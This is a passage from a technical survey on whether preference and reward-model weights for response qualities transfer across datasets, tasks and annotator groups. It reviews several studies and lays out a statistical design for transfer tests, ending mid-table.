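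PRISM would suit comparisons between groups because it records who its annotators are. A sample record in *PRISM-X* (2026) gives a person's age, gender, education and employment, along with a statement of what they value. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) regresses harmfulness scores in PRISM on such characteristics. Women's scores were about 4.2 points lower than men's, with an interval from 2.5 to 5.9. Differences between age groups were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The kind of conversation mattered at least as much, with scores 6.1 points higher in conversations on controversial topics than in unguided ones.

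These are differences in the level of the scores, and they don't show whether the groups weight qualities differently. If women gave every response four points less than men did, the difference between any two responses would stay the same, and so would the weights. Testing for a difference in weights requires a term that combines group membership with each sub-axis:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_j (w_j + d_j G)\left(s_j(A) - s_j(B)\right)}}$$

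Here $G$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, so $d_j$ is the difference between their weights on sub-axis $j$. The test must also allow for different choice noise in the two groups.

Individual weights are difficult to estimate from PRISM because each person contributed at most 50 examples, which *Drift* (2025) considers too few to build a reliable reward model of one user. *Drift* also warns that a person's stated profile may not match the preferences they apply when they annotate. Pooling people into groups would help with the shortage of examples, but not with this mismatch if the groups were based on what people said they valued.

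### Two explanations for a flip

A weight may change sign between two datasets because the judges want different things, or because they applied the same rule to different material under a different labelling procedure. Both explanations fit the clearest conflicts.

| Result | If the judges differ | If the material or labelling differs |
|---|---|---|
| Informality and jokes do well on Reddit and badly in HH-RLHF and PRISM | Reddit users enjoy humour more than paid annotators do | Reddit's jokes may be funnier, and nobody asked its users to vote for the most helpful reply |
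| HH-RLHF favours refusals of violent or illegal requests, and LMArena penalises refusals | LMArena users care less about safety than the crowdworkers did | LMArena users judged replies to their own requests, while some crowdworkers had to identify the more harmful reply |

The material certainly differs in the first case, because people wrote the replies in SHP and language models wrote those in HH-RLHF (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, 2026). A language model in 2022 may have been bad at jokes. If so, the feature "uses humour" would measure wit in SHP and failed attempts at it in HH-RLHF.

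In the second case, the instructions could explain much of the conflict. Crowdworkers were asked to pick the more harmful reply, not the one they would want to receive. They might have voted against refusals if they had been using LMArena to get help with their own questions.

Movva and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the seven datasets differ in judges, prompts, responses and procedures all at once. PRISM and Community Alignment are a little closer to a controlled comparison because their instructions were the same, but they record preferences differently. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* notes that PRISM's annotators rated every response from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's marked only their favourite of four.

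Li and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because the people and the models judged identical pairs, so differences in the writing of the jokes or the choice of prompts can't explain the results. But the human judges had written the prompts and knew what they wanted, whereas the models had only the text and a standard question. The comparison of short stories also gave every annotator the same question. The disagreements among its annotators are the best evidence here of real differences between people, although the comparison can't measure their individual weights precisely.

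Asking both groups to judge both sets of material would show how much each explanation contributes. Suppose informality has a weight of 0.3 when Reddit users judge Reddit replies and −0.2 when paid annotators judge HH-RLHF's replies. If the paid annotators then judge the Reddit replies and the weight is 0.2, changing the judges accounts for 0.1 of the total difference of 0.5, and changing the material accounts for the other 0.4. This split could differ for the HH-RLHF replies, so the Reddit users would need to judge those too. Both groups would also have to answer the same question, because otherwise different wording could explain the 0.1.

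## What happens to weights across tasks and domains

A sensible judge gives safety a lot of weight when someone asks about mixing dangerous chemicals and almost none when they ask for help with algebra, so weights that differ between tasks may be right. But they can also differ because each task had too few choices to determine them, or because each has its own label artefacts. Testing a task's weights on new prompts from the same task would expose a shortage of data but probably not the artefacts. A stricter test is to predict choices in a task whose labels weren't used to fit the weights.

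### Weights for 69 shopping tasks

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EcomWriteBench*, ran both tests on writing for online shops. Their benchmark has 69 tasks in 13 categories, including product descriptions, gift recommendations and customer-service replies. They defined 37 sub-axes, which they call abilities, ranging from correct formatting to empathy. Each task uses only those that apply, about 15 on average. Three language models scored each response from 0 to 10 on most sub-axes, and Liang and colleagues averaged the three scores. People who work in retail compared the responses in pairs. The main experiments used only the 18,780 pairs on which all the annotators favoured the same response.

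Liang and colleagues fitted global weights to all the tasks together, then weights for each category, and finally weights for each task. For every pair $p$, they subtracted the rejected response's scores from the preferred response's, and divided each difference by its standard deviation in the training data. Writing $\Delta_p$ for the resulting list of differences, the three sets of weights are

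$$w^{\text{global}} = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{all tasks}} \left[1 - w \cdot \Delta_p\right]_+^2$$

$$w^{\text{category}} = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{category}} \left[1 - w \cdot \Delta_p\right]_+^2 + \lambda \lVert w - w^{\text{global}} \rVert^2$$

$$w^{\text{task}} = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{task}} \left[1 - w \cdot \Delta_p\right]_+^2 + \mu \lVert w - w^{\text{category}} \rVert^2$$

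The bracket $[z]_+$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so a pair adds no penalty once the preferred response leads by at least 1. A lead of 0.4 adds 0.36, and a deficit of 0.5 adds 2.25. The terms with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pull each set of weights towards the weights one level above, so the category's weights can inform those of a task with few labelled pairs.

This pull can make weights look more stable than they are. If $\mu$ were very large, every task in a category would have the same weights, however differently people judged the tasks. Liang and colleagues tried eight values each for $\lambda$ and $\mu$ and got the best predictions on new queries with $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.03$. The category weights were therefore not tied to the global ones, and the task weights were only weakly tied to their category. Even a weak pull matters where the data provide little information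 about a weight. In 81 of the 1,069 combinations of task and sub-axis, no pair of responses differed by more than half a point, so the choices could hardly move the weight.

### New queries and unseen tasks

Liang and colleagues tested the weights on new queries by splitting each task's queries into five parts, fitting the weights on four and predicting the choices in the fifth. They tested them on unseen tasks by leaving out one whole task at a time and fitting the weights on the others. This second test covers 68 tasks because it excludes the only user-reviews task, which had no other task in its category from which to fit category weights. The table shows how often people preferred the response with the higher weighted score.

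| Weights | New queries from known tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82.52% | 82.59% |
| Global | 85.15% | 84.64% |
| Category | 87.09% | 84.84% |
| Task | 88.96% | – |

On new queries, a task's own weights beat the global weights by 3.81 points. The order of the four rows stayed the same when the scores came from any one of the three language models alone, so the advantage doesn't depend on one particular model. Task differences evidently help predict choices, at least for the same annotators and kinds of response.

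On unseen tasks, the global weights beat equal weights by 2.05 points (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.95). This result tests frozen weights directly, which the comparisons of datasets and annotator groups mostly did not do. It also avoids a problem with units, because Liang and colleagues applied the standard deviations from the training tasks unchanged to the unseen task.

Global weights learned without a task improve on equal weights by 2.05 points. This is about 32% of the 6.44-point gain from the task's own weights, and 78% of the 2.63-point gain from global weights whose training data include the task. (The first gain covers 68 tasks and the other two cover 69, but this makes little difference.) The 78% is high mainly because removing one task out of 69 hardly changes a shared set of weights. The 32% is more relevant to whether weights learned elsewhere can replace a task's own, and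 it suggests that they mostly can't.

Category weights beat global weights by 1.94 points on new queries from known tasks, but by only about 0.2 points on unseen tasks, which was not statistically significant. A category contains about five tasks on average, so much of the advantage on known tasks probably came from the labels of the task being tested. Liang and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ for the unseen tasks using the results on those tasks. A very large $\lambda$ turns category weights into global ones, so with this choice category weights could hardly have done worse than global weights.

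The task weights could not be negative, which may hide sign flips between tasks. They were also fitted to unanimous pairs, which are easier to predict. On a larger set of 39,321 pairs with a majority preference, these weights were right 77.3% of the time, against 72.7% for equal weights. If this set includes all the unanimous pairs, as its definition implies, accuracy on the rest was about 67% with task weights and 64% with equal weights, a gain of about 3 points, or half the gain on the unanimous pairs.

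### Do the differences between tasks make sense?

For food-delivery recommendations, 42% of the weight went to structure and format. For reminders to buy a product again, 56% went to style and language, even though only three of the 37 sub-axes belong to that group. When Liang and colleagues resampled the queries 300 times, structure still came first for food delivery in 98% of the samples, and style came first for reminders in 84%. For user reviews, the category with a single task, the leading group stayed the same in only 51% of the samples.

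Liang and colleagues explain the first result by noting that food recommendations appear in a fixed layout, which a badly formatted response would break. This is a plausible reason for judges to care more about format. For reminders, they say that the input largely determines the content, so the responses differ mainly in how naturally they read. But this could change the weights even if judges cared about content just as much as they do elsewhere. Liang and colleagues also gave both explanations after seeing the weights, when it is easy to find a reason for almost any pattern.

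### Overfitting when labels are scarce

Liang and colleagues also repeated the fitting with fewer labels. In the table, "independent" weights are fitted only on the task's own pairs, while "pulled" weights come from the three-level method with the best settings for that amount of data. The figures are averages over three random samples.

| Pairs per task | Global | Independent | Pulled |
|---|---|---|---|
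| 11 | 83.5% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| 21 | 84.5% | 80.4% | 85.4% |
| 52 | 85.1% | 84.0% | 86.6% |
| 105 | 85.1% | 86.0% | 87.3% |

Eleven pairs are too few to determine about 15 weights. Weights fitted independently for each task from so few pairs predicted new choices less well than equal weights, which were right 82.5% of the time without using any labels. Such independent weights would vary widely between tasks by chance, and a researcher could easily mistake that variation for judges changing their priorities. With 105 pairs per task, the independent weights overtook the global ones, so letting weights differ between tasks then improved predictions overall.

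The pull towards other tasks improved prediction most when labels were scarce. With 11 pairs per task, it improved on independent weights by 5.6 points, and the best values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ were both 3. With all the labels, the improvement was 0.4 points. Scarce labels are also the condition in which a strong pull makes a comparison of the fitted weights least informative.

### Difficulty and discrimination

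Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on search results. A language model compares the documents found for one query, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns its comparisons into scores. Scores from different queries have no common scale. To create one, the language model also checks every document against five yes/no criteria, and Schmidt and colleagues link the answers to the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Documents take the place of students, and criteria take the place of exam questions:

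$$P(\text{pass criterion } c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_c(\theta - \beta_c)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the document's relevance. The difficulty $\beta_c$ is the relevance at which a document has a 50% chance of passing the criterion, and the discrimination $\gamma_c$ sets how steeply that chance rises with relevance. The table gives the values for NanoBEIR, a suite of 13 search datasets, and BRIGHT, a suite of 12 search tasks that require more reasoning. The same language model, Qwen3.5-397B, judged both suites.

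| Criterion | Difficulty, NanoBEIR | Difficulty, BRIGHT | Discrimination, NanoBEIR | Discrimination, BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the right topic | −2.57 | −3.22 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Contains useful information | −2.00 | −1.83 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Discusses the particular detail | −0.25 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Answers directly | 0.71 | 1.85 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 2.50 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

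With NanoBEIR's values, a document with a relevance of 0.71 has a 50% chance of answering the query directly, a 98% chance of being on the right topic, and a 9% chance of treating the topic in depth. If its relevance rises by 1, its chance of answering directly rises to 76%.

Discrimination is the closer analogue of a preference weight. If someone estimated a document's relevance from its five answers alone, with $Y_c$ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the answers would affect the estimate only through the weighted sum $\sum_c \gamma_c Y_c$. A criterion with twice the discrimination $\gamma_c$ would therefore count twice as much.

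Schmidt and colleagues fitted each criterion's difficulty and discrimination on all but one dataset in a suite, froze them, and predicted the answers in the remaining dataset. Their baseline used only each criterion's pass rate in the other datasets. The prediction error (log loss) was 60.6% lower than the baseline's on NanoBEIR and 46.5% lower on BRIGHT. Setting every discrimination to 1 while keeping the difficulties raised the error by 1.1 to 1.3% on NanoBEIR and 2.0 to 2.4% on BRIGHT across two language-model judges. If the baseline error on NanoBEIR is 100, learned discriminations reduce it to 39.4 and equal ones to about 39.9, so the learned discriminations contributed almost nothing to the transfer.

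The table helps explain why. The discriminations for NanoBEIR and BRIGHT have a cosine similarity of 0.99, mainly because both sets are close to equal weights. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with a vector of five equal numbers, so the match between them is weak evidence of stability.

Much of the predictive success came from parameters that Schmidt and colleagues did not freeze. For every query in the held-out dataset, they fitted a scale and an offset to the same answers they were predicting. In their full NanoBEIR fit, the model removed 81.4% of the baseline's squared error. The scale and offset accounted for 40.6 percentage points of that reduction, the Bradley-Terry scores for 33.2 and the criteria's pass rates for 7.6.

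The test also doesn't directly measure human preference. It predicts a language model's answers to yes/no questions, and the discriminations cannot change which of two documents for the same query ranks higher, because that depends only on the Bradley-Terry scores. Stable discriminations would show that a criterion tracks relevance about equally well in different datasets, but not how much people value it.

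### Criteria that transfer without learned weights

A list of criteria can be useful in a new domain even without learned weights. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a rubric, or list of grading criteria, from 70 pairs of general conversations in HelpSteer3-Preference. A language model proposed criteria for each pair and revised them until applying them identified the preferred response or the model ran out of attempts. Xie and colleagues then selected a varied subset of the criteria and grouped them under five headings, such as factual accuracy and strict compliance with requirements. They tested a language-model judge using this rubric on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models.

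| Domain | Without the rubric | With the rubric | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70.37% | 77.00% | +6.63 |
| Mathematics | 89.29% | 91.89% | +2.60 |
| Code | 74.90% | 76.95% | +2.05 |
| Safety, should refuse | 94.68% | 96.64% | +1.96 |
| Safety, should respond | 85.42% | 85.35% | −0.07 |

The rubric helped in mathematics and code, although it came from general conversation. However, the judge received no numerical weights, so it chose how to combine the criteria, and it could interpret them differently for each task. For example, it applied "strict compliance with requirements" to a function that returned the wrong type of data, and "factual accuracy" to premature rounding in a mathematics problem. A rubric's wording can therefore transfer while the meaning and importance of its criteria change.

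Some of the improvement may come from giving the judge any sensible guidance. With the same judge, a handwritten prompt adapted from another benchmark raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 85.67% to 87.09%. The rubric raised it to 88.11%, so the handwritten prompt achieved more than half of the rubric's improvement. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that criteria from general chat may miss the nuances of specialised domains such as adversarial safety.

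Other work also transfers something other than preference weights. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on Amazon reviews writes new criteria for unseen users in a separate category, CDs and vinyl. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) freezes the learned features on new tasks and learns the reward again. With five or ten answers from a user, this improved accuracy by up to 14.91% over the strongest alternative. This design makes sense if people mean the same thing by a quality in every task but value it differently.

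*Automated Quality Assessment for LLM-Based Complex Qualitative Coding* (2025) moves fixed weights between domains. It combines two signals, confidence and diversity, to assess how well language models assign themes to text. Global weights performed within 0.003 of domain-specific ones, which the paper presents as evidence that weights transfer. But two signals have only one relative weight, and the correlations after transfer were weak, between −0.121 and −0.268, so the combined signal explained at most about 7% of the variation in the outcome. The 0.003 difference could mean that the right weights carried over or that the choice of weights hardly mattered.

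### Predicting a task's weights in advance

To test whether a stable rule connects tasks to weights, a researcher can predict an unseen task's weights from its description and only then look at its labels. A simple version is

$$\hat{w}_{k,j} = a_j + \sum_m b_{j,m}\, z_{k,m}$$

where $\hat{w}_{k,j}$ is the predicted weight of sub-axis $j$ in task $k$, and each $z_{k,m}$ describes the task, such as how dangerous its requests are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier tasks give a safety weight of 0.1 plus 0.8 times the danger of the request. A task with algebra questions, at a danger of 0, should have a safety weight of 0.1, and one with questions about explosives, at a danger of 1, should have a weight of 0.9. If questions about medicines have a danger of 0.5, the rule predicts a weight of 0.5. A fitted weight close to 0.5 would support the rule, even though it matches neither of the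 other two tasks.

Researchers need to write a task's description before seeing its labels, because otherwise they can easily choose a description that explains the weights they already found. The number of tasks also limits how complicated the rule for predicting weights from descriptions can be, since ten thousand choices from three tasks still provide only three examples of how weights depend on tasks. As a control, researchers can predict the new task's choices using weights meant for a different task. If those weights do just as well, the description has not improved the prediction.

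Liang and colleagues' category weights were a simple test of this kind, using only the category name as a description. They improved on the global weights by about 0.2 points on unseen tasks, while a task's own labels added 3.81 points on new queries. The categories may be too broad to capture what judges want from a particular task. Or much of the task weights' advantage may come from patterns in the scores and labels that no task description could predict. Testing finer descriptions, such as the full prompt that ArmoRM's gate takes as input, might help distinguish between these explanations.

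A language model can also predict weights without seeing labels from any other task. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a language model a prompt and a list of criteria, then ask which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting every pair in both orders. If the two answers agree, the ratio of the more important criterion's weight to the other's should be $\alpha$, a fixed number above 1. If the answers disagree, or the model considers the criteria equally important, the ratio should be 1. Yang and colleagues put these ratios in a matrix and use its principal eigenvector as the weights, which match the ratios exactly when the ratios are all consistent with each other.

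Suppose that for an algebra question, the model rates correctness above both clarity and formatting and considers those two equal. With $\alpha$ set to 2 for illustration,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & 1 & 1 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.25 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.25 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

so correctness gets half of the weight and the other two get a quarter each. Real comparisons can contradict each other, for example by ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. If the matrix is too inconsistent, the model makes all the comparisons again with its earlier answers and reasons in view.

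Yang and colleagues report that these weights consistently predicted preferences better than equal weights on six benchmarks. Since the weights depend only on the prompt and the criteria, they cannot have been fitted to artefacts in the labels. But each benchmark sample has only one labelled pair of responses, which is far too little data to fit weights for an individual prompt and compare them with the predicted weights. The result therefore supports the rule's preference predictions, but the weights themselves could still be wrong.

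*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, training a model on human preferences to write both the criteria and their weights for each research question. About 22% of its 75,251 criteria have negative weights, which penalise particular errors or omissions. Whether the trained model works in other domains is still an open question. Liang and colleagues' tasks would allow a more direct check, because they have descriptions, a shared list of sub-axes and enough choices to fit weights for most tasks. A researcher could have a model predict the 69 sets of weights from the descriptions alone, then compare each set with the weights fitted to people's choices.

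## How to run a transfer test of weights

Liang and colleagues tested frozen weights on unseen tasks, but they didn't allow negative weights or compare groups of annotators. A fuller test has seven steps. The checks on the scorer and the sample come first because, if either fails, there may be no need to collect new labels.

Before starting, researchers should write down which results would count against the weights. Otherwise they can easily explain a flipped weight as a difference in taste and a stable one as a real preference. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, set such rules in advance for an audit of 12 language models that scored student essays. Two of the predictions failed, and Sunkavalli reported both.

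### Check that the scores mean the same thing

Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if its items measure the same thing in different groups of people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) also describes a weaker form, metric invariance. To apply it to a sub-axis, write the clarity score $s$ as

$$s = \nu + \lambda q + \varepsilon$$

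where $q$ is the response's true clarity, $\nu$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is the loading and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Metric invariance requires the same loading in both datasets but allows the constant and the error to differ.

The constant cancels in pairwise comparisons, but the loading affects the fitted weights. Suppose one unit of true clarity is worth 0.8 to the judges in both datasets. If the loading is 1 in the first dataset and 0.5 in the second, and there is no scoring error, the fitted weights per point are 0.8 and 1.6. Even with equal loadings (metric invariance), the weights can still differ, because a score with more random error tends to get a smaller weight.

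Sunkavalli's audit shows both kinds of difference. The models' average scores for the same 977 Brazilian essays differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A constant difference like this wouldn't affect the weights. But on two of four sets of English essays, the models also compressed the scale, scoring weak essays too generously relative to strong ones. They showed no such pattern on the third set and stretched the scale on the fourth. This amounts to a change of loading between datasets, which would change the fitted weights.

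Many standard checks detect only differences in strictness. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a rating model with terms for each rater's severity and for how hard it is to score high on each dimension. The model has no separate loadings, so it could miss the differences that matter most for weights. A more direct check is to have people score a sample of responses from each dataset, then compare between datasets how steeply the scorer's ratings rise with theirs. This probably requires several hundred responses, because even with 100 essays Sunkavalli couldn't tell whether correcting the slope improved on correcting the average alone.

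A criterion can also mean different things to different scorers. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, asked six language models nine yes/no questions about sentences from commercial documents, most of them in French. The correlation between two models' answers ranged from about −0.06 to 0.73, depending on the criterion and the pair of models. No two models agreed consistently on all nine. These correlations exclude sentences on which every model in the main panel answered no, which removes the easiest agreements, but the models still evidently read some criteria differently. One criterion covered mandatory requirements without specifying whether "mandatory" meant legally, contractually or operationally necessary.

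Predictions can still stay accurate when the scorer changes. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) learned a bank of criteria and their weights using one language model as the scorer. They then froze the criteria and weights and tried four other models as scorers. Accuracy on RubricBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs, was 82.8% with the original scorer and between 77.4% and 82.4% with the others. Without the criteria, the same five models scored between 55.2% and 63.7%. This is good evidence that the whole system works with different scorers, but the scores on individual criteria could still differ. To test the weights, a researcher would need to refit them with each scorer.

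*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends testing whether a scorer's ratings stay stable under small changes to its prompt before comparing them with people's ratings. Researchers should also use the same version of the scorer throughout, because moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered Sunkavalli's essay scores by 133 points on average and changed how well they agreed with people's scores. It is also worth scoring each sub-axis in a separate request, which roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models.

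### Find out how stable the weights can be

Even two samples from the same dataset give slightly different weights. You can measure this by randomly splitting the prompts in half, fitting the weights on each half, and calculating their cosine similarity, then repeating with new random halves, perhaps 100 times. All the pairs for a given prompt should go into the same half; otherwise the halves will look too much alike.

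Suppose two datasets have 10,000 pairs each, and the weights learned from two halves of the same dataset have an average cosine of 0.90 in the first and 0.86 in the second. If weights learned from half of one dataset and half of the other have an average cosine of 0.85, they agree nearly as well as sampling error allows. A cosine of 0.40 would be a clear change. Each comparison uses samples of 5,000 pairs, since larger samples would give more precise weights and raise the highest cosine that sampling error allows.

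If the weights learned from two halves of a single dataset have a cosine of only 0.5, the researcher should stop and collect more data or merge overlapping sub-axes, because a low cosine between datasets would otherwise mean very little.

### Change one thing at a time

The third step is to run the crossed design already suggested for Reddit users and paid annotators, in which both groups judge both sets of pairs with the same instructions. Researchers can then compare the two groups on the same material and scores, and compare the same annotators' weights across the two sets.

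Sunkavalli's audit shows that changing several things at once can mislead. The models' severity relative to people's shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations between the Brazilian essays and the English ones, but the two collections differed in language, genre, students and scoring rules. Sunkavalli then had the models rescore some of the Brazilian essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones. That change alone shifted severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations. For several models, changing the form of the question had as large an effect as changing the collection.

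The wording needs to stay fixed as well. Blumer and colleagues gave language models each comparison in 50 wordings that seemed equivalent, and found that the wording could strengthen or weaken the effect of particular features. The order of the responses should vary at random, because some judges favour responses in a particular position. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, picked the first of two baby names 82% of the time.

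Showing annotators some pairs twice also helps, because two groups can't be expected to agree much more often than their members repeat their own labels. When Rair and colleagues showed five procurement experts the same sentences again, each expert repeated their earlier label about 71% to 90% of the time.

### Fit without sign constraints and report intervals

Sun et al. and Liang et al. both required their weights to be zero or positive, so neither analysis could find a sign flip. A transfer test should allow any weight to be negative and give an interval for each. One way to get the intervals is to resample whole prompts many times and refit the weights each time. If some annotators judged many pairs, the resampling should also keep each annotator's judgements together.

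Suppose the weight on length is 0.20 in one dataset, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.35, and −0.10 in another, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.10. The difference is 0.30, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.55. The weight has probably changed, but its sign may not have, because the second interval includes zero.

Testing many sub-axes makes false alarms likely. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51% when no weight has changed. Researchers should use a stricter threshold for individual weights, or begin with the Swait-Louviere test, which compares all the relative weights at once.

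### Compare with equal, shuffled and in-domain weights

The fifth step is to freeze the weights from the first dataset, predict choices in the second, and calculate the retained gain. The equal weights should take their signs from the first dataset, and the in-domain weights should come from pairs in the second dataset that the test doesn't use.

A further comparison is to assign the transferred weights to the sub-axes at random, perhaps 1,000 times. If many of these shuffled versions predict as well as the original, it hardly matters which sub-axis has which weight. Sunkavalli used a similar control when testing whether correcting for severity would change a ranking of models. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs, but even the largest reversal was well within the range that shuffled corrections produced.

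Learned weights sometimes make a large difference. When Sun and colleagues replaced the learned weights on their selected criteria with equal weights, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. They had learned the weights on a different dataset, HelpSteer3, so the rule that sets the weights for each prompt transferred successfully. They didn't fit weights on RubricBench, so the retained gain is unknown.

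Detecting smaller differences in accuracy requires many more pairs. Suppose equal weights predict 72% of choices in the second dataset and in-domain weights predict 74%. If transferred weights predict 73%, the retained gain is (73 − 72)/(74 − 72), or +50%. If they predict 71%, only two percentage points lower, the retained gain is −50%, and the researcher would have done better to ignore the first dataset.

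The number of pairs needed to tell them apart depends on how often the transferred and equal weights pick different winners. On those pairs exactly one of them is right, and on all other pairs they are right or wrong together. If they disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference itself. With $d$ at 10% and $n$ at 1,000, the standard error is 1 percentage point. A measured lead of 1 point then has a 95% interval from about −1 to +3 points. Even if the 2-point gain from in-domain weights were known exactly, the retained gain could lie anywhere from about −50% to +150%.

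The next table gives the number of test pairs needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

| Share of pairs on which the weights disagree | Pairs needed to tell 73% from 71% | Pairs needed to tell 73% from the equal-weight 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 15,700 |

Suppose transferred weights and equal weights make different predictions on 10% of 10,000 pairs, and equal weights predict 72% of all pairs correctly. If transferred weights predict 73%, the interval for their lead is 0.4 to 1.6 points, and the result is positive. If they predict 71%, they trail by 0.4 to 1.6 points, and the result is negative. If the interval includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

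These numbers are minimums. The gain from in-domain weights also has sampling error, so the interval for the retained gain should come from resampling all three accuracies together. Judgements by the same annotator also tend to be correlated. If each annotator judges 50 pairs and the correlation within an annotator's results is 0.02, the required number of pairs roughly doubles (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98).

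### Plant an artefact

If every weight appears stable, this may be because the test can't detect artefacts. The researcher can check by planting one. Spangher and colleagues planted a footnote mark to test their screening procedure, and the same method works for transfer tests.

You can check the test by adding a meaningless mark to 55% of the preferred responses and 15% of the rejected ones in the first dataset. Only the preferred response then has the mark in 46.75% of pairs (0.55 × 0.85), and only the rejected response has it in 6.75% (0.15 × 0.45). If you include the mark as an extra sub-axis, its weight should be close to the logarithm of 46.75/6.75, or about 1.9. In the second dataset, you add the mark to 35% of all responses, preferred or not, so its true weight is zero. The test should show that the weight has collapsed to near zero.

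The researcher can then weaken the artefact until the test no longer detects it. For example, marking 40% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones gives a weight of about 0.44. If the test doesn't detect when a weight of this size disappears, it can't rule out natural artefacts of the same size. If the researcher plants the mark the same way in both datasets, its weight should look stable, as it would for any shared artefact.

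The opposite check uses simulated judges. The researcher picks a set of weights, uses it to generate choices in both datasets, and measures how often the test correctly finds the weights stable. The two checks give estimates of how often real weights and artefacts would pass, which can replace invented probabilities such as 0.8 and 0.3. The estimate for artefacts applies only to artefacts like the planted ones.

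### Edit the responses

The last step tests whether the weighted qualities cause judges' preferences, by having judges choose between two versions of a response that differ in one quality. Blumer and colleagues used such minimal pairs to check their regression weights. The method suits short responses, such as names and numbers, because making a longer explanation clearer usually changes its length as well.

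Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues reduced this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) by rewriting every response twice. A language model first added a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Judges compared the two rewrites, so both had any general effect of rewriting. People judged 100 pairs for each of five features, with three votes per pair.

For some features, the edited pairs gave different results from ordinary data. In a sample of data used to train reward models, when only one response in a pair contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. The correlation between jargon and people's choices was lower in the edited pairs than in the training data. The correlation for list formatting was substantially higher, and the correlations for length, vagueness and flattery hardly changed. A positive weight on jargon in the original data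 may therefore have reflected other qualities of the responses that contained it. However, the edited pairs also had new prompts and new annotators, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature may make people notice it more.

Fixed rules can make cleaner edits when a task has definite answers. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared four versions of each response: the correct original, one made wrong by changing a final number or a single operator in a program, one with a harmless prefix added, and one with both changes. This design separated the effect of correctness from that of the prefix. The reward model gave the correct version the higher score in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons. But in the mathematics problems, the edit changed only the final answer, so the lower scores might reflect the mismatch between the answer and the working.

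Edits should go in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and counts the evidence as stronger if both edits change the reward as expected. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instructs the language model to preserve every other aspect of the response and then reassess its own work. Having the scorer rate both versions on every sub-axis would be safer than relying on that reassessment. Editing responses from both datasets is also worthwhile, because *BiasReducer* (2026) reports that the most useful edits for correcting reward models vary between datasets.

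The weights can be used to predict how often each edited version should win. If an edit raises clarity by one standard deviation and the weight on clarity is 0.3, the edited version should win about 57% of the time. If the edit also raises length by 0.2 standard deviations and length has a weight of 0.3, the prediction rises to about 59%. The actual win rate may well be further from 50%, because the two versions share most of the unscored qualities that add noise to choices between ordinary pairs. Checking whether sub-axes with larger weights produce larger effects is therefore a better test than checking whether the win rates match the exact percentages.

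Small weights take many votes to test. A weight of 0.5 predicts a win rate of 62% for a one-unit edit, and about 130 independent votes give an 80% chance of detecting it. A weight of 0.1 predicts 52.5%, and the same chance of detection takes about 3,100 votes. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines people's reactions to particular words, also notes that subtle effects can require an extraordinarily high number of ratings.

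When responses are too long to edit or compare, an alternative is the design in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026). Two language models answer a prompt, and the user sees and rates only one answer, picked at random. The analysis uses the features of both answers. This design avoids artificial text, but the features still vary together, and users may weigh them differently when rating one answer than when choosing between two.

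### Reading the results

Most patterns of results have more than one explanation:

| Pattern of results | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|
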